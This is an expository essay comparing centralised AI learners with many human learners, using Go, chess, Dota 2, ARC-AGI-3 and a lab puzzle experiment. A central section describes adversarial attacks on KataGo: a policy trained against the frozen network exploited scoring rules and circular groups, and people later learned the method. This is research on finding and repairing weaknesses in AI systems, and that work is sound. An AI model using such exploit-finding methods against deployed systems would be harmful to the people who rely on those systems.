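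Tension in professional Go games stayed level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has remained high. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first programs to use tree search guided by random sampling, such as Crazy Stone from about 2006. It is hard to see why professionals would have copied those programs, since Silver (2016) describes AlphaGo's later 5–0 win over the European champion as the first time a program beat a professional on a full-sized board. Something else may have started the change in style, and the AI programs of 2016 may then have increased tension further.

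This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because tension doesn't measure strength. Among amateurs, it falls steadily as players improve, since beginners crowd their stones together in unsettled local fights. Professionals could have become more willing to leave several fights open after 2008 without choosing better moves by KataGo's standard. The evidence for the date is weak. Cerioli and colleagues had about 150 games for each four-year period, and they fitted a straight line to the whole series, which can confirm a rise but not show when it started. Both studies also rely on KataGo, although Cerioli and colleagues checked its ownership estimates against another program, Leela Zero.

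AI is still the most likely main cause of the improvement in opening moves. The improvement happened suddenly, in the same two years that the programs appeared, while most other influences on professional Go work gradually. The tension results are a reason to think that some aspects of play were already changing before 2016.

### Five centuries of chess openings

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's chess training with human games going back to 1475. They used all 135 recorded games from before 1800, larger numbers from the nineteenth century and roughly 10,000 games per decade after that. For each period they calculated the entropy of White's first move, which measures how widely players spread their choices. An entropy of *H* bits is the same spread as 2^*H* equally popular moves.

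| | Entropy, bits | Equally popular moves with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million updates (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 | 6.8 to 8.1 |

Early human players nearly always opened by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, and later generations gradually added other openings. AlphaZero instead began by giving all 20 legal first moves equal weight, then narrowed them down. The table shows these opposite trends clearly, but the levels aren't comparable, because noise added during training leaves every first move with some weight in AlphaZero's network.

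Human players started with a good move, which is still among the best, and took centuries to test the alternatives fairly. AlphaZero had no preferred move to give up, so it played millions of games in which it tried moves that any beginner would know to avoid.

It also learned in a fairly regular order. Much like human beginners, it learned the value of the pieces first, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 updates. Between 25,000 and 60,000 updates, standard openings appeared and considerations such as king safety became important. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, looked through games between successive versions and thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. Matches between the versions only slightly supported this. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 updates added an estimated 365 rating points in tactical openings and 343 in quiet ones.

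The Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening, shows what one central learner can miss. Black has two main replies, a pawn move and the Berlin defence, a knight move. Most players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it fashionable at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two runs gave the Berlin about 90% of the weight, and came to favour it soon after mastering the basics. The other two gave nearly as much weight to the pawn move.

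Experts consider the two replies about equally good, so none of the four programs was making a mistake. But someone who consulted only one of them would have received a strong recommendation that another run would have reversed. DeepMind needed several separate runs to find out that both moves are good. Human players collectively kept both in use without anyone planning it, even if they undervalued one of them for decades.

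### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Anyone with a copy of AlphaZero's weights has everything the program learned, but a chess player can't read ideas from weights. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of those ideas. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns, which they called concepts, that lay behind whole sequences of moves. They kept the concepts that a second program could learn from examples and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. For each concept, they selected positions to use as puzzles.

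Four of the world's best players took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers reported the scores without naming the players.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
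|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In total, the four players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. All four improved, but the fourth did so by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured agreement with the program, not whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

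The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the ideas. In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the good square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough that, in one line, White could give up the queen and still stand better. One grandmaster, who had chosen the natural move, called AlphaZero's version clever. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept at first, and two of the four new ones after studying it.

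The players didn't learn another concept, which involved valuing space over material. One grandmaster solved one of its puzzles before the lesson but got a new one wrong afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, perhaps because long experience made them favour familiar plans. Schut and colleagues suggest that more time or more examples might have helped.

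Teaching people a program's ideas is slower than copying a file. A research team needed a new method and several rounds of hard analysis to teach three or four ideas to each of four exceptional players. Less gifted players would presumably need more help. Professional Go players seem to have learned more from programs since 2016, but over several years and with strong programs available for daily study.

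### Why board games suit centralised learning

The rules of Go and chess are exact and short enough to write into a small program, so a simulated game is a real game. Unlike Cursor's engineers, AlphaGo Zero's designers did not have to simulate a user, because the program played against itself.

Each self-play game also costs very little, since it uses only some electricity and computing time, although 30 million games need a lot of computing. A professional tournament game can take most of a day, and the player may lose money and standing after a defeat, which discourages experiments.

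The score is also certain, because the rules decide who has won, and it is known soon after the last move. AlphaZero's designers gave up a little of this certainty to save time by letting the program resign in 80% of its chess games once its expected score fell to 5% or less. It played the remaining 20% to the end.

Finally, the board and the rules are the same everywhere and don't change from year to year, so a good move in a given position is good for every copy of the program. Unlike bakers, who may have an oven that runs hot at the back, professional players have no local conditions to learn, so the pooled estimate stays the best one however many games any one of them has played.

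Human players use knowledge of their opponents. Schut and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose a slightly inferior move because it will confuse their opponent, or simplify a winning position because they are tired. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself and has no use for such choices. These choices can win games between people, but they were never going to be enough against a program that had played millions of games.

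## Weaknesses that self-play missed in Go and Dota 2

A program that learns through self-play practises only on positions that it and its copies reach. As it improves, both sides stop making the moves that lead to certain kinds of position, so those positions almost disappear from its training. The program can misjudge them without losing, because its opponent has the same weakness and never tries to reach them.

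Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so any program has to generalise from a tiny sample of them. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that self-play may not converge when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program's exploitability is how much better a perfectly prepared opponent would do against it than against a flawless player. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but any opponent that reliably beats the program puts a lower bound on it.

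*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling's finding that a program may learn too little about important positions deep in the game if it starts every training game from the opening position.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In 2022, Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, which was then the strongest freely available Go program and had rated professionals' moves in the study by Shin and colleagues. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't imitate KataGo. Its tree search got KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

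The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early version, available because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the team matched it against a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more before each move.

The first attacker won by exploiting the scoring rules for computer Go. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while the attacker still had stray stones inside KataGo's territory, and the rules gave KataGo no points for that area. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this strategy with a rule against passing early, then repeated the attack.

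The second attacker found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human amateurs can easily beat the attacker, so it is strong only because it was trained against this kind of opponent.

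### The circular groups

A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a simplified explanation in *Ars Technica article about go*, posting as lightvector. He thinks the network evaluates a group by something like following it in every direction until each path ends, counting the empty points that keep it alive. On a ring the paths never end, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and overestimates the group's safety. Wu estimates that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, and some of the remaining groups survive anyway.

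Training therefore does little to correct the mistake. AlphaGo Zero's training counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so if the network predicts 1 and then loses, the squared error is 4. If this happens in one position in 1,000, it adds only 0.004 to the average error, and slightly better predictions in ordinary positions can usually reduce the average by more than that.

### From the machine to human players

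A machine was the first to win games by exploiting this weakness, and people then learned the method from it. Wu had noticed a few years earlier that several Go programs misjudged circular groups, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but mostly to study and practise, so few had a reason to look for strange ways of beating it.

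Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before play begins. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time in an official match against KataGo in 2026, because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

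Pelrine could also apply the idea to programs he hadn't studied. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another strong program. The attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies. Nine games is a small sample and the settings may have differed, but a person who understands why a strategy works can adjust it when the opponent replies differently.

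Other people have since repeated the attack on at least five Go programs. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread by RobertJasiek and gennan, one user mentions a report that a player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade, succeeded with it. The attack was much easier to pass on than the concepts Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters, probably because anyone can see a ring of stones on the board.

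### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with circular groups. He added more such positions as online players found new arrangements, until the share reached a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

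Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two defences. In the first, they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a transformer. KataGo's network combined information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suspected that this was why it judged large groups badly. The table gives the results of these attacks, with one figure added from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work.

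| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the rows don't show a steady trend, but each repair left a weakness that an attacker could exploit. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had met at least 95% of the time when given enough search. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, still won 81% of games at 512 simulations. It won only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had some effect.

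All the attacks in the table use circular groups. The groups differ in size and in what they enclose, but a person who knows how to handle one can handle the rest. KataGo apparently learned each variation separately, without learning the general concept. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and ends up reviving a group it had already killed. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

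The transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is under little pressure to explore, but they can't exclude a weakness in neural networks generally. They suggest training against a larger and more varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this approach in a two-player fighting game. Programs trained against a range of opponents were harder to exploit than the program they had started from, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks.

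KataGo has continued to improve. According to its training site, the current training run had produced over 95 million games by 2026, and volunteers were using a strong new network released that April. The Go analysis company AI Sensei reports that KataGo has also adopted transformers. There appears to be no published attack on these newer networks. They may be much harder to beat with circular groups, but their higher ratings aren't evidence of that, because the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks.

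### OpenAI Five against the public

In the computer game Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and can see only the part of the map near their team. OpenAI Five, a program from OpenAI, used copies of one neural network to play all five heroes. It made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, compared with about 150 moves in Go.

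The Dota 2 program began with random weights and used no records of human games (OpenAI). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how training averaged proposed weight changes across as many as 1,536 processors, as in Hinton's account of identical copies. The program played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. The designers also randomised the heroes and some of their equipment, because they expected human opponents to try many different strategies.

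In June 2018, an early version of OpenAI's Dota 2 system played 180 years of the game every day (The Verge Today's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans*). The final version trained for 180 days over ten months. At the same rate, that would be about 32,000 years of play, although OpenAI changed the amount of hardware during training.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, two games to none. The match allowed only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Irpan (2019), in a blog post the next day, calculated that 17 heroes allow about 9.8 million line-ups. The same calculation for all 117 gives over 4 billion times as many, so the program had mastered only a small part of the full game. Irpan also predicted that if enough ordinary teams played OpenAI Five, some would eventually win.

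OpenAI's engineers knew that clever strategies could beat their earlier one-against-one program, and OpenAI invited the public to look for similar weaknesses in its new program. From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against it. The program won 7,215, or 99.4%. People gave up early in 3,140 of the games, sometimes before play began, and OpenAI counted these as wins for the program. Excluding them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

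Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. The first to win was Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, which took 45 minutes, according to ONE Esports. Another team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, or spreading out to attack several parts of the map at once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reports that one team won ten games. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. There is little on record about how they won.

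The ten-game streak is the best evidence of a real gap. Even a team that beat OpenAI Five half the time would have only about one chance in 1,000 of winning ten games in a row. A team from the public was unlikely to be that much better than the world champions, so its strategy probably gave it the advantage. Berner and colleagues report that the program relied heavily on large group fights, and that early versions fell behind when opponents avoided them. Split-pushing may have worked because a team that spreads out avoids such fights, although the published accounts don't establish this.

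### How much rare defeats matter

Many varied opponents may find weaknesses that a single learner misses, and the Dota 2 event supports this. Games with and against the public added up to 10.7 years of play (Player.One), an amount the program's training in June 2018 would have produced in under an hour and a half. In those games, people found a strategy that repeatedly beat the program by exploiting a weakness that months of self-play had not removed.

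KataGo fits that view less well, because thousands of people used it for about three years without finding the winning strategy. Another centralised learner found it, after being trained only to beat KataGo and allowed to play a fixed copy of it as often as necessary. Variety probably helps less than a deliberate search for weaknesses by a person or program. The people who came later still helped by applying the strategy to other programs and giving Wu new positions to train on.

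The high win rates, however, suggest that these gaps hardly matter in ordinary play, which seems right for most uses of KataGo. Large circular groups are so rare in professional games that Wu had trouble finding examples to train on, so the weakness should have little effect on the ratings in Shin and colleagues' study. It also matters little to a student who wants advice on an opening.

An average taken over ordinary games is a poor guide once opponents can choose the situation. Suppose a program fails in one ordinary game in 1,000, but in nine out of ten games against someone who knows its weakness. If one opponent in 100 knows it, the overall failure rate is

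0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

or ten times the ordinary rate. The rate will keep rising if the strategy spreads, as it did among Go players. The public had only four days to play OpenAI Five, so its 99.4% is a measurement from before most teams could have learned how anyone had won.

The harm done by a failure also matters. If each success gains 1 point and each failure loses 200, then 1,000 uses gain about 800 points at the ordinary failure rate and lose about 1,000 at the higher one. Losing a game does almost no harm, but Wang and colleagues mention financial trading and self-driving cars as areas where similar failures could be disastrous. Copies of one model also share the same weakness, so they can all fail in the same situation, while people with different training are less likely to all fail together.

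A centralised learner can pass on a repair just as widely once someone has found the fault, but finding a fault can take far more computing than repairing it. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Searches that need less computing might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that looks for varied situations in which a program plays badly, without training an opponent for each search.

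## Unfamiliar games: how many attempts people and machines need

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five could play as many practice games as their designers could afford. A learner facing a game that nobody has played before starts without any practice games. Its performance depends on its sample efficiency, which is how much it learns per attempt, and on the general knowledge it already has. In early 2026, people were far ahead of AI systems at such games. By the end of the year, the best systems had caught up on one well-studied set of them, but only under some conditions.

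### A test made of unexplained games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of 135 small games, 25 public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced.

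The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared new games with existing ones, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Every level after the first had to remain unbeaten through a million random moves, so that a player could not get far by luck.

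Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, without having seen it before. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level, and returned the other games to their developers. The common statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this selection rule. It describes what ten people can do between them, and an individual player may well fail.

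### How the score works

The score depends on the number of actions (key presses and clicks). An action is a much smaller unit than a game of Go, but the player sees a new picture after each one and can learn from it.

For each level, the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent completes the level in *a* actions, its score for the level is

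min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks 50% would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as people.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

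An agent can score above 100% on a single level. The foundation describes the limit as 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which allows 132%. The extra credit can only make up for wasted actions on other levels of the same game, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent completed.

To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. An agent that finished just within the limit would get 4% for the level. One that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7% overall. A score below 1% therefore means the agent completed hardly any levels, and can't be used to estimate how much more practice it would have needed.

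### The scores during 2026

When the foundation released the test in March, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%.

Scores then rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize tested the same month, scored 30.16%, according to Strands Agents, a project that makes software for AI agents. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report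 on results the foundation announced that month.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

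The March models played with a plain prompt that carried each reply forward to the next turn, a setup close to the later standard harness.

### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In these games it sends the model each new picture as a grid of numbers, passes the model's action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier turns the model can still read.

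Current models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they act. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and shortens long histories to fit what the model can read at once. The weights and the games are the same, and the model gets no extra attempts, so the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores comes mostly from how much information it retained between turns.

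With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter and 35.2% using the standard harness. Keeping a fuller record of the game seems to have mattered more than reasoning at length before each move. In an example from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard.

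TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two kinds of score by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago and don't have to choose which thoughts to keep after every key press.

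Some other harnesses give the model much more help. Before the release, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Such a harness can contain strategies that people worked out, so a high score may partly reflect what those people learned.

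### Whether Astra learns as fast as people

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. It had expected models to need many more, even after they could solve the games.

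By this measure, people have lost their advantage per action in these games. But the conditions favoured the machine in one important way, because the score doesn't count time spent thinking. Testers asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they used, so it made sense for them to press a few keys and see what happened. A model can reason for as long as its budget allows before each move. If the foundation had paid people to save actions, they might have used fewer.

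The model matched people's performance per action, but at a much higher cost per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. People received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The gap reflects 2026 prices more than differences in learning.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still were by September. The foundation believes that models had trained on puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt had not explained the numbering. A developer could likewise make thousands of games similar to the public ones and train a model on them, so that the model had practised for games meant to be new to it. This practice would help less with the private games, which deliberately use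 different rules, but it would still help somewhat. There is no public evidence of how much it contributed to the rise in scores.

### People, reasoning models and reinforcement learners

An earlier paper, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), compared several kinds of learner on the same simple video games. The human data came from records of 32 people who had played in a brain scanner. Each person played six of the twelve games, which had nine levels each, and had 60 seconds per level. Coloured squares stood for the objects, and players had to discover which ones to collect, push or avoid.

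The researchers gave the games to eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, which read each position as text. They also tested DDQN, a reinforcement learner that trained separately on each level with 100,000 updates to its weights. The designers of another program, EMPA, had given it a list of the kinds of rule such games can contain, and it worked out which rules fitted its observations.

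The researchers measured speed by counting the steps each learner took before its first win on a level. They calculated how far the distribution of those counts was from the human distribution, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means identical.

| Learner | Levels solved | Distance from people's learning times | Median steps to win again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 0 | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 11% to 65% | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
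| EMPA | 64% | 0.49 | 34 |
| DDQN | 28% | 3.07 | 189 |

When the reasoning models won a level, they took about as many steps as people did. DDQN needed far more experience and still solved few levels. The older view that machines make up for slow learning with huge numbers of attempts therefore fits DDQN much better than it fits the newer reasoning models.

People still solved more levels than any of the models, and they improved more after a first win. Some of the smaller models repeated the route that had worked the first time, even after their reasoning had included a shorter one.

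The percentages aren't strictly comparable, though. People moved on after a minute, while a model stayed on a level until it had won twice in a row or used up its steps. The models also received general hints about how such games work. The speed comparison leaves out levels the weaker models never won, because those levels have no time to a first win. All eight models have downloadable weights, and none was the strongest available by the end of the year.

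### Learning the rules by changing the weights

The reasoning models in these tests learned a game without changing their weights. Everything they found out was in the text they could read while playing. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that does change its weights as it plays.

Researchers broke the public ARC-AGI-3 games down into mechanics, which are rules such as "this tile rotates any piece placed on it". They tested WARC, a small neural network that predicts the next picture from the last three pictures and actions. Each time a mechanic operated counted as one exposure to it. After every move, WARC compared its prediction with what happened and adjusted its weights 20 times, using a mixture of recent and older moves so that it didn't forget what it had learned.

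The researchers scored only the cells that each mechanic altered, because a program that predicts no change gets 98.8% of the cells in the whole picture right. They considered WARC to have learned a mechanic once its accuracy reached 80% and stayed there.

WARC learned about four in five of the 69 mechanics during a single play of each game, and half of them within about 80 exposures. When the researchers froze its weights, it learned only one in seven. Much of what it learned carried over to moves it hadn't seen. After one move upwards, for instance, it could predict the first move to the left. It also generalised too far: after learning how an object moves, it tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall it met.

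Eighty exposures is far fewer than the 10,000 or more interactions such programs usually need. It still seems like a lot by human standards, since a person often sees what a key does after pressing it once or twice. However, Onoda and colleagues did not measure how many exposures people need.

Predicting the rules was also far from enough to play well. Adding WARC to a simple program that explored each game by looking for new positions raised the program's score from 0.15% to 0.46%. Even with perfect predictions of every move, the program scored only 1.39%, because it had no way to identify which results were worth aiming for.

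### What players know before the first move

People start a new game with a good idea of what its goal might be. They also expect objects to persist, collide and block each other, and some to chase or flee. The ARC-AGI-3 designers relied on this basic knowledge when they made games without instructions.

The machine results suggest that such knowledge helps a great deal. DDQN started with none and learned very slowly, while EMPA started with a list of possible rules and solved nearly as many levels as the best reasoning model. WARC had trained on recordings of people playing other games. Without that training, its average accuracy on the altered cells fell from 69% to 35%, even with the same number of updates. Adding more games to the earlier training kept improving WARC's predictions, but using more than two recordings of the same game helped little.

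This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments took away people's prior knowledge to see how much they slowed down. But it makes it unlikely that a better general method of learning alone explains how quickly people learn new games. A large part of their speed probably comes from experience elsewhere, and programs learn much faster when they have something similar.

### What this means for a comparison with many people

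The central system in the invented example made 2,000 attempts a day, and the 10,000 people added 50 lessons a day to their shared stock. At 100 attempts per lesson, the system would have added only 20 lessons a day and fallen behind. At 40 it would have kept pace, and at two it would have added 1,000 a day. The system could be almost 40 times less sample-efficient than the people and still stay ahead, as long as it kept what it learned.

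But the systems in these tests did not keep what they learned. Astra's weights stayed the same throughout, and Onoda and colleagues discarded each adapted copy of WARC at the end of its recording. The next copy to play the same game has to work out the rules for itself, as with most deployed models.

Developers could train the shared model on records of its games, or let other copies read its notes, as Tablan did with written rules. Astra's notes would be a promising place to start, because ARC Prize found that they recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation the model had devised for each game. In the invented example, a system that needed two attempts per lesson would keep up with the people even if only one lesson in 20 reached the shared model.

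## A laboratory experiment on finding and passing on a strategy

Go professionals improved after strong programs became available, but we can't observe how they would have played over the same years without the programs. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) compared groups with and without machine players in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. They divided 1,155 people into 30 populations that solved the same kind of puzzle, and added machine players to half of the populations. A peer-reviewed version, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026), appeared in *Nature Communications*.

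Each puzzle was a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Following a link changed the player's score by −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. A player made ten moves and could see only the links leading out of the current node. Near the start, links were worth up to 200 points. The 400-point links lay further in, and a player had to take at least three losses of 50 to reach them. A player who always took the best visible link could score at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted three losses first could score 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

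Taking a single loss did not open any of the 400-point links, so a player who took one and then went back to safe moves saw no benefit. The baker who has to change both the water and the oven temperature faces the same difficulty.

Each population had five generations of eight players. The 15 human-only populations contained 600 people. In the 15 mixed populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. First-generation players practised alone, then recorded their solutions to four new networks. Later players practised on two networks, saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which. They watched the chosen player solve four networks, repeated the moves and tried each network themselves, then recorded solutions for the next generation. Nobody met the same network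 twice, so players had to learn a general rule.

### Six networks and a thousand

First-generation players practised for five minutes, which gave people time for six networks. The machine trained on 1,000 in about the same time.

The machine was a small neural network trained by a form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. It estimates how many points each available move will bring by the end of the game. After a move, training shifts that estimate towards

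reward just received + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next move

Suppose the machine reaches the 400-point links with seven moves left. Without the factor of 0.99, its estimate for that position would rise towards 2,800. The losing move that led there would then be worth 2,750, the one before it 2,700 and the first 2,650. Over many games, the value of the large rewards spreads back to the opening move. The machine started with random moves, so it took losses as readily as gains and sometimes reached the large rewards by luck. It still learned the short-sighted strategy before the better one.

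The machine played many more games than the figure of 1,000 networks suggests. The paper's methods section gives 20,000 games, while a chart in the supplement gives 5,000. Even 5,000 is over 800 times the six games each person played. At 50 seconds per game, a person would need 14 hours to play 1,000 networks and about seven working weeks to play 20,000 games. After six games, the machine would still have been moving at random, so its advantage was in how quickly it could finish training, not in how much it learned from each game.

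### One discovery among 600 people

In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found the best strategy, in the fourth generation, and four others learned it from that person. None of the 195 people in the first generations of either kind of population found it.

The 600 people attempted about 6,000 networks in total, more than the machine's 5,000 games (the lower count), so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. Each person stopped after ten networks. Later players mostly copied people who had avoided losses, and nobody combined the few results that favoured accepting losses.

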